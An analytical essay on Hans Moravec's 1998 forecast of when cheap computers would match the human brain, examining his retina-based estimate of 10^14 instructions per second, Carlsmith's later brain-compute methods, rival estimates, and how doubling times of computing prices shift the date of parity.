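# When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain? The Hardware-Parity Forecast and the Assumption That More Computing Power Gives Better Performance

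## What the 1998 paper argued

Hans Moravec's short paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimates the computing power of the human brain at 100 trillion instructions per second and predicts that cheap computers will match it in the 2020s. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had worked on robot vision since the early 1970s and had come to think that robots failed mainly because their computers were too slow. He was forecasting hardware parity, the point at which a computer, usually one at a stated price, performs as many useful operations per second as the human brain is estimated to perform. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, counts Moravec's work among the classic analyses of when AI will be able to do what people do. But a hardware forecast is informative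 about AI only if faster computers also perform better, and that claim needs separate support.

The Journal of Transhumanism received the paper in December 1997 and published it in its first issue in March 1998. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had just founded the journal, which welcomed subjects that mainstream journals avoided as too speculative. Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, posted the abstract to a mailing list on 23 March. Most later readers know the journal as the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Its own history dates that name to November 2004, but Mark Walker (2001), then its editor, had announced the name in July 2001 in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The text was also a chapter of Moravec's book *Robot*, published by Oxford University Press in 1999, and it has the brisk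 style and sparse references of a book chapter.

### The four steps

Moravec measures computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one very basic operation of a processor. His December 1999 article for Scientific American, *Rise of the Robots*, gives the examples of adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. Apple's iBook laptop, which he planned to mount on a robot, cost $1,600 that year and ran at a little over 500 MIPS. He estimates the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is about 200,000 times the iBook's speed. That gap is a little over five orders of magnitude, each of them a factor of ten.

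He does not number his steps, and his abstract begins with the last of them, but the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain does the work of about 100 million MIPS. (He scales this up from the retina, whose job he could compare with that of robot vision programs.)
2. The price of computing falls exponentially, so that the power a fixed sum buys keeps doubling.
3. A machine of 100 million MIPS will therefore cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.
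4. AI performance improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, so human-level performance follows.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain depends on efficient software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec grants that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. His figure is for "very efficient programs" that use 1 MIPS to reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole, without having to model how the individual neurons do it.

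The $1,000 price matters just as much, because the date of parity depends on how much the computer costs. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998, at tens of millions of dollars each, were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he wrote that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available and the machine was needed for physical simulations. Human-like computers would make economic sense once they cost less than humans, and he used $1,000 to represent that price. This is why he forecast parity for home computers in the 2020s rather than for supercomputers in about 2008.

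The last step turns the hardware forecast into an AI forecast. According to the abstract, AI machines improve "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". A summary of the matching book chapter, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, states more bluntly that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". In the paper, Moravec pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

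### Three claims that run together

If the first three steps are sound, they establish what kind of computer hardware will be on sale. A conclusion about human-level AI requires more, and it helps to name the claims involved separately.

- *Existence*: hardware at parity will exist, at about $1,000, by the 2020s.
- *Sufficiency*: such hardware is enough for human-level AI, given the right software.
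- *Arrival*: the right software will turn up soon after the hardware does.

People have combined these claims in different ways. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's doctoral adviser, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient and that the field lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls him joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy thus thought that far less hardware was enough than Moravec did, and for that reason could not believe that faster hardware would bring the software along. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom borrowed the figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second and expected the best supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008. He gave software a separate timetable, guessing that neuroscience would need about fifteen years to supply the principles. Carlsmith estimates how much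 hardware is probably enough, but adds that the right software "may be very hard to create".

Moravec argues for existence at length. The brain estimate, the price record and a survey of chip technologies all serve it.

Moravec only partly argues that 10¹⁴ instructions per second would be enough to do what a brain does. The retina comparison estimates how much computing the brain's work would take if programmers could reproduce all of it as efficiently as they had reproduced edge and motion detection. He assumes that they could do this for language or planning. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he called the idea that more computer power will eventually lead to human-level abilities "my assumption", and said it would count against the idea if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers had matched the whole brain. The article defends the assumption with two propositions,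 that the brain's behaviour arises entirely from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law. These imply that *some* computer could do what a brain does, but not that 10¹⁴ instructions per second would be enough.

The paper predicts the arrival of human-level AI by extrapolating from a historical pattern. Machine performance had risen when AI researchers got faster computers and stalled when they did not, so it should go on rising up to the human level. Moravec argues for the pattern but assumes that it will continue. The assumption is clearest in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in his exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (1998), one of several reviewers who pressed him on this step. There Moravec calls computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, while allowing that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers got an enormous amount of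 it overnight. He writes that he assumes a feasible amount of engineering trial and error can produce AI, because evolution produced natural intelligence in a limited number of tries, at most 10¹⁸ by his count. He also sketches a small model in which an ordinary research computer starts at 100 MIPS, its power doubles every year, and full AI requires 10⁸ MIPS. This millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so full AI arrives in year 20. The model includes nothing that could delay the software, so the software is ready in the same year as the hardware.

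Moravec gave later dates elsewhere. In his flood metaphor, the water covers the peaks by about 2048, and *Rise of the Robots* predicts robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. That article gives the hardware gap itself thirty or forty years to close, so its later date seems to come at least partly from a slower hardware forecast, and not only from an allowance for writing the software. Moravec never quite says how long the software should take once the hardware is there.

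### Running a system and making one

Producing software also takes computing power, at least when a machine learns it from examples. This is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer holds in something like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. In an example from Carlsmith, EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP for one image. Running it on ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them, therefore takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, since many instructions only move data, but the two are close enough to compare in estimates that may be off by an order of magnitude or more.

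The 10⁹ FLOP per image is inference compute, the operations a finished system uses each time it produces an answer or a move. Training compute is the total used beforehand to produce the system. It is usually far larger, because training involves running the system many times and adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about 5 million games. If a hypothetical program uses 10⁹ FLOP per answer and must run a billion times during training, its training takes at least 10¹⁸ FLOP.

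Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is the speed needed to run a mind and doesn't include the computation needed to create one. He recognized the difference in the 1998 paper, noting that developers had trained the text and speech programs of the day over months or years, while each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He imagined factories whose supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would do the learning once and copy the result into every machine. But he did not work out how much training a human-level system would need, and his date for parity does not depend on it. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. If human-level software is made this way, when it arrives depends partly on whether hardware can supply the computation for training, which is a different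 and larger quantity than the one Moravec estimated.

### Four shapes of return

Even if performance depends on compute, meaning either the speed of the machine or the number of operations it performs, the form of that dependence matters a great deal. There are four simple possibilities.

One of them needs a scale for skill, the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two players' ratings determines the expected result. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. Equal ratings give 0.50, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 points 0.76 and 400 points 0.91. Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s, had a rating just above 2,800.

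The numbers in this table are made up, and serve only to show the shapes.

| Compute | Proportional (images sorted per second) | Logarithmic (Elo rating) | Saturating (% of answers correct) | Falling (% of answers correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,200 | 86 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 89.6 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 89.96 | 30 |

With proportional returns, ten times the compute gives ten times the output. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same fixed gain, here 200 points, so each gain requires ten times as much compute as the last. With saturation, performance approaches a ceiling that more compute does not raise. In the table the ceiling is 90 percent, and each tenfold increase closes nine tenths of the remaining gap. When performance falls as compute or model size rises, researchers call this inverse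 scaling.

The shapes give very different results over the range Moravec considered, from 100 MIPS to 100 million MIPS, which is six orders of magnitude. Proportional returns would multiply output a millionfold, while the logarithmic column would gain 1,200 points. The saturating system would get nearly all of its gains in the first two orders of magnitude, and the system in the last column would perform better on the old computer.

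His phrase "at the same pace" could mean either of the first two. If compute doubles every year, logarithmic returns of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase add about 60 points a year, so on a chart performance appears to keep pace with hardware. It would stop appearing to as soon as the doublings slowed. Whether returns are logarithmic also depends on the scale used to measure performance. A lead of 200 Elo points multiplies the ratio of expected points won to points lost by about 3.2, so if a program's rating grows logarithmically with compute, that ratio grows as a power of compute.

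The hardware-parity forecast requires performance on each important ability to keep rising with computing power until it reaches the human level, somewhere near 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The gains need not be proportional to the increase in computing power, because human-level performance is a fixed target that slower gains can still reach. If performance levelled off below that target, the forecast would fail however cheap computers became. If performance rose too slowly, the forecast would be right about the hardware but wrong, perhaps by decades, about when human-level AI would arrive.

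## Estimating the brain's computing power

To estimate the brain's computing power, Moravec compared a piece of nervous tissue whose job biologists understood with a computer program that did the same job. The brain does not execute instructions that he could count, so he used the program's instruction count as a measure of the tissue's computing power. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because its function is simple compared with that of other neural tissue and robot vision researchers had already written programs for similar operations.

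### From the retina to the brain

The human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one patch of the image, indicating a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec counts this as a million detections per image, and takes the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one detection, so the retina's work comes to

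10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

which is 1,000 MIPS. The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec puts at 100,000 times the retina's. If brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as retinal tissue, matching the whole brain takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS. That is the 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, of his forecast.

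The inputs are round numbers, and some are less certain than others. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, traces the figure of ten images a second to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec chose that rate because people cannot distinguish separate frames above it, but he acknowledged that they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would multiply the estimate by five. The size of the retina affects the estimate more. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Carlsmith also cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which makes the volume 0.4 cubic centimetres. With that volume, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls from 100 million MIPS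 to about 4 million.

The method has the advantage of not requiring a theory of how neurons compute. Paul Hughes, one of the paper's reviewers, objected that networks of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each neuron, might also process information, in which case Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied, in the same exchange as Hanson's criticisms, that he had compared a computer with the whole retina as a working unit, so the retina's output already included the contribution of whatever mechanisms it uses. He allowed an exception if the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

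Neuroscientists have described many retinal functions that Moravec did not count, and Carlsmith lists several. The retina can anticipate the path of a moving object, signal that an expected flash has failed to arrive, adjust to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, and suppress vision while the eye jumps between points. So 1,000 MIPS covers only part of what the retina does. It is hard to estimate how much computing power the rest would add, since some of it, such as adapting to the light level, may take little computation.

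### Neurons or volume

The larger doubt is about scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec recalled in 2004 that when he first made the retina comparison, in the mid-1980s, he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second for the brain. For the 1998 estimate he scaled by volume instead, because "brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones", and the result rose tenfold. Two details don't quite fit this account. Carlsmith attributes the higher figure, 10¹⁴, to *Mind Children*, which came before the 1998 paper. And the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, differ by a factor of only 1,000, so scaling by them would give 10¹², not 10¹³.

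Carlsmith works out what happens to Moravec's 10⁹ operations for the retina under each plausible basis for scaling.

| Basis for scaling | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | about 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

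Moravec's figure is at the top of the range for volume. Though he did not spell it out, scaling by volume in effect assumes that the average neuron in the brain does a hundred times the work of a neuron in the retina. A billion instructions a second spread over the retina's 100 million neurons is ten per neuron, while his estimate for the whole brain works out to 1,000 per neuron.

Moravec's figure looks more reasonable once we count synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about a billion synapses in the retina, or ten per neuron, whereas neurons in the brain have 1,000 to 10,000 each. If the amount of computing depends on the number of connections, a brain neuron ought to count for a hundred or more retinal ones, and Moravec's figure is about right or somewhat low.

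In his 1998 review of the paper, Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a study of brain emulation with Bostrom, argued that differences in tissue structure make volumes impossible to compare, and he compared neuron counts instead. He pointed out that the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina has 10⁸, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large by that measure. He concluded that Moravec's 10⁸ MIPS "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure. Moravec did not mention the error in his reply.

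Sandberg also made an independent estimate, which is higher. It starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he assumed has 30 billion cells.

1. The cells form columns of about 100 neurons, each column representing a single state, so there are about 10⁸ columns.
2. Each column connects to about 1 percent of the others, which makes 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ links.
3. About 100 spikes, or nerve impulses, pass along each link every second, for a total of 10¹⁶.
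4. If a computer needs one instruction to handle each spike, the brain is worth 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS.

This estimate is a hundred times Moravec's, but it is sensitive to its assumptions. Thirty billion cells in groups of 100 make 3 × 10⁸ columns, which Sandberg rounded down to 10⁸. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the rounding alone lowers the result by a factor of nine. The rate of 100 spikes a second is also high for a single neuron, though a column of 100 neurons would reach it if each neuron fired once a second.

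Moravec defended volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons cost an animal about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should maximise computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He granted that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare with it. But he thought the bias could run in either direction. His figure of 10⁸ MIPS would be too high if evolution had packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent. It would be too low if the need for transparency had ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain was free to use. He also objected that Sandberg's second estimate, which counts spikes, measures the brain's activity ("the fuss in doing it") rather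 than "the final computation that matters".

The evolutionary argument is sensible, but it only shows that scaling by volume is a fair default. Moravec did not always follow it himself. When he compared a 100-MIPS robot with a housefly, he again scaled by neuron count, giving each of the fly's 100,000 neurons a thousandth of a MIPS.

### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec thought that computer chess supported his figure. In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in a six-game match. It used 256 special-purpose chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined, so an ordinary computer would have needed

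200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second

to keep up. That is about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match bore out the retina calculation.

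Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got the figure of 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own estimate of the brain's, so the comparison would have fitted any estimate. If he had put the brain at a billion MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about 1/300, and at 10 million MIPS about 1/3. With Sarpeshkar's larger figure for the retina and a brain of 4 million MIPS, it would have been about 80 percent. Each of these sounds possible for a champion who had devoted his life to chess.

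The same paper shows that the range of possible efficiencies is wide. Moravec estimates that humans do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which for a brain of 100 million MIPS is an efficiency below one part in 10¹⁴. Chess presumably suits the brain better than long division does, but the paper doesn't establish how much better.

The comparison between Kasparov and Deep Blue counts against estimates below about 3 million MIPS, since Kasparov could hardly have used more than his whole brain. But that minimum depends on the 16,000 instructions, a figure based on how chess programs of the time worked. Later programs play as well with fewer instructions, which lowers the minimum. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who also reviewed the paper, guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 evaluators, so that less than $6,000 of parts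 would add 3 million MIPS to a desktop computer. He remarked that if such equivalences counted, the hardware for human-level AI was already on sale in 1998.

*Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a draft of the matching book chapter, goes through the retina calculation without mentioning chess, so the estimate does not depend on Deep Blue. Both versions also check the estimate against the brain's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each estimated MIPS, which is about the usual ratio in computers. Moravec partly undercuts this check when he explains that manufacturers settle on that ratio because it suits machines that interact with people. The ratio then reflects customers' preferences about memory, which are little evidence of how fast neurons compute.

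### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 study, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published. He doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is a well-defined quantity. Suppose a town has a steel bridge, and someone wants to know how many bricks it would take to build another. No number of bricks is clearly "equivalent" to the steel, but one can study the bridge and become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, without knowing the minimum. Carlsmith similarly tries four ways of finding a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform.

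He gives most weight to the *mechanistic method*, which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. What happens inside a cell can affect a person's performance only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. He uses such a low rate mainly because of the brain's limited energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. In the simplest model, each arrival raises or lowers the receiving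 neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival to cover complications, so the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The estimate must also cover the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Modelling a neuron as a very simple unit, like those in artificial neural networks, and updating it every hundredth of a second takes 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, this again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks that learning fits into the same range, and that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, such as slowly diffusing chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, add little. The agreement between the ranges does little to confirm them, because he chose the low and high ends by judgement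 and calls them "neither principled nor fully independent".

Some evidence points to much higher estimates. One research group trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so a whole brain of such networks would need about 10²¹. Counting a brain's parts may also tell us less about its computing power than it seems to. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations.

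But the mechanistic method can badly overestimate the computing power of a machine whose workings are unknown. Carlsmith applies it to the V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it actually delivers. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way if what the brain achieves depends on the combined activity of large groups of neurons. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive overall, but warns that the experts he happened to talk to may have leaned that way.

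Moravec's *functional method* takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can do, estimates the computing power needed for that work, and scales it up to the whole brain. His own figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, depending on the scaling factor. Carlsmith then replaces that figure with one based on two neural networks trained to predict the firing of ganglion cells, in salamanders and in primates. These need roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second, which raises the estimate to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. The comparison is not quite fair to Moravec, because predicting exactly when a cell will fire is a different task from detecting edges, and the networks probably use more computation than the task requires. Still, there is a large gap between an efficient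 hand-written program and the software researchers obtained by training, which uses 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation per cell.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) also applies the functional method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. The image-sorting program EfficientNet-B2 needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second.

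1. Matching people fully at this task would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
2. The visual cortex contains 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons and devotes about 1 percent of its capacity to such a task, so the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain.
3. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Other assumptions widen the range to 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and treats the result only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not much too low.

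Carlsmith's *limit method* uses physics to set an upper bound. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the same power could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, about 10²¹ if each erased eight, and about 10¹⁹ with the multiplier circuits of 2020. This limits the computing power needed to match the brain only if the brain erases at least as many bits as the FLOP that would replace its work. In theory, a complicated computation can erase very few bits. Several of the experts were confident that the brain erases far more than that, and Carlsmith mostly believes them, but he does not consider the limit strict.

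The *communication method* estimates the brain's computing power from how fast information moves around it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points in a network. A standard supercomputer test measures TEPS by timing searches of a large random network, which depend more on moving data than on arithmetic. For the brain, AI Impacts counts each spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second at each, the brain performs about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Multiplying the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

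This estimate is the size of a supercomputer that passes messages as fast as the brain does. It equals the brain's computing power only if the brain has the same balance of arithmetic to communication as a supercomputer, and it is hard to see why it should. The estimate also depends heavily on which machine is compared with the brain. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 chip and thought the chip had at least as much. That reasoning puts the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, a hundredth of the low end of AI Impacts' range. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

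Combining the four methods, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary at under 10 percent. The first figure is ten times Moravec's, a small difference given how rough both calculations are.

### The spread of estimates

Carlsmith surveys other attempts to estimate the brain's computing power. The most common approach multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate. Bostrom, who also borrowed Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, made such a calculation in 1998. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, carrying 100 signals a second of five bits each, and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁴ connections performing 200 calculations a second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. The results differ mainly because people assume different synapse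 counts and firing rates. With Carlsmith's firing rate of 0.1 to 1 per second, Bostrom would have arrived at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Agreement among such estimates is weak evidence, because a mistake in the shared approach would affect all of them.

Kurzweil later made estimates of the functional kind too, based on programs that reproduced what small regions of the brain do, and set an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular person's brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for brain emulation at several levels of detail. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level to lie between modelling individual spikes (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and modelling the cells' metabolism (10²⁵ FLOP/s).

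| Estimate | Operations per second | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by neurons | 10¹² to 10¹³ | Matching what the brain achieves |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | Matching what the brain achieves |
| Sandberg, columns and spikes | 10¹⁶ | Simulating signals between groups of neurons |
| Bostrom, synapses and signals | 10¹⁷ | Simulating signals between neurons |
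| Kurzweil, connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Simulating signals between neurons |
| Kurzweil, programs for brain regions | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Matching what the regions achieve |
| Kurzweil, upper bound | 10¹⁹ | Simulating one person's brain |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, averaged groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Simulating neurons in bulk |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual spikes | 10¹⁸ | Simulating neurons |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | Simulating the brain's chemistry |
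| Carlsmith, mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Simulating neurons just closely enough to match what the brain achieves |
| Carlsmith, networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Reproducing the output of neurons |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Matching what the brain achieves |
| Carlsmith, energy limit | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | The most that conventional arithmetic could do on the brain's energy |
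| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | A supercomputer that moves information as fast as the brain |

The estimates span 31 orders of magnitude, mostly because people are answering different questions. The computing power needed for a simulation has no natural upper limit, since one can always include more of the chemistry, and a very detailed simulation would be a wasteful way to do useful work. For example, a program that tracked every transistor in a V100 chip would do far more arithmetic than the chip itself.

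The estimates relevant to Moravec's forecast are those of the computing power needed to match what the brain achieves. Most lie between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, and his 10¹⁴ is near the middle. They also depend most on efficient software. If programmers can reproduce the brain's abilities only by imitating its neurons, or by training networks that use as much computation as those that predict the responses of retinal cells, the hardware has to be hundreds or thousands of times faster, and perhaps more.

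Errors of this size shift the forecast less than one might expect, because Moravec assumed that computing power for a given price keeps doubling. Raising the estimate tenfold, from his 10¹⁴ to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, delays parity by about 3.3 doublings. Raising it to 10¹⁸, for a simulation that models every spike, delays parity by about thirteen.

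## The price of computing and the date of parity

How long a doubling takes depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The vertical scale is logarithmic, with each major division marking a thousandfold increase, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Moravec's points bend upwards, so the growth rate was itself rising.

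### A century of falling prices

Between 1900 and 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than calculation by hand, which amounts to a doubling about every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold, doubling about every two years. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the later doubling times as two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year at the time of writing.

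The yearly doubling is based on the fewest years of data. The same chapter lists personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and a little over 100 in 1997. That is a tenfold rise in four years, or a doubling about every 14 months. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) credits students in a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University with the figures for 1987 to 1994.

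Moravec attributed the acceleration to competition and to computers' growing role in designing their successors. The time to bring a new generation of machines to market fell from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. He saw no sign of a slowdown and, based on the curve, thought doubling times might shorten further.

Moravec knew that many engineers disagreed with his forecast. In the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its finest details measured 3 micrometres, experienced engineers had warned that heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of light would soon end the progress. The industry solved those problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years. In 1996 similar warnings appeared, now about details of 0.1 micrometres and factories costing a billion dollars. Moravec expected existing methods to last another decade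 and new components that use the wave behaviour of electrons to take over gradually after that. Those components never replaced ordinary transistors in commercial chips, so his forecast could come true only through the technology he had expected to run out.

### From a 1998 desktop to 100 million MIPS

To turn the curve into a date, we need the power that $1,000 bought at the start and the doubling time:

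years to parity = doubling time × log₂(100,000,000 ÷ MIPS at the start).

Moravec's writings contain more than one possible starting point. He says that a single AI program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, and that a personal computer had a little over 100 MIPS in 1997. But the personal computers used for AI cost a few thousand dollars each. If 100 MIPS cost $3,000, $1,000 bought only about 33 MIPS.

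| MIPS for $1,000 at the start | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in 1998 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 100 in 1997 | 19.9 | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 33 in 1997 | 21.5 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |

Assuming a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 delays the date of parity by 17 to 21 years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only 3.3 years at the faster rate and 6.6 years at the slower.

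Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate". That rate was one doubling a year, which gives 2016 to 2019 in the table, whereas a doubling every 18 months gives dates in the 2020s from all three starting points. Part of the difference may come from how the curve is drawn. Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, reads its extrapolation as reaching the brain's level around 2020. Moravec also seems to have allowed some margin. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, says again that power for a given price had doubled each year in the 1990s, and then allows "two or three decades" to close a millionfold gap, although two would be enough at one doubling a year.

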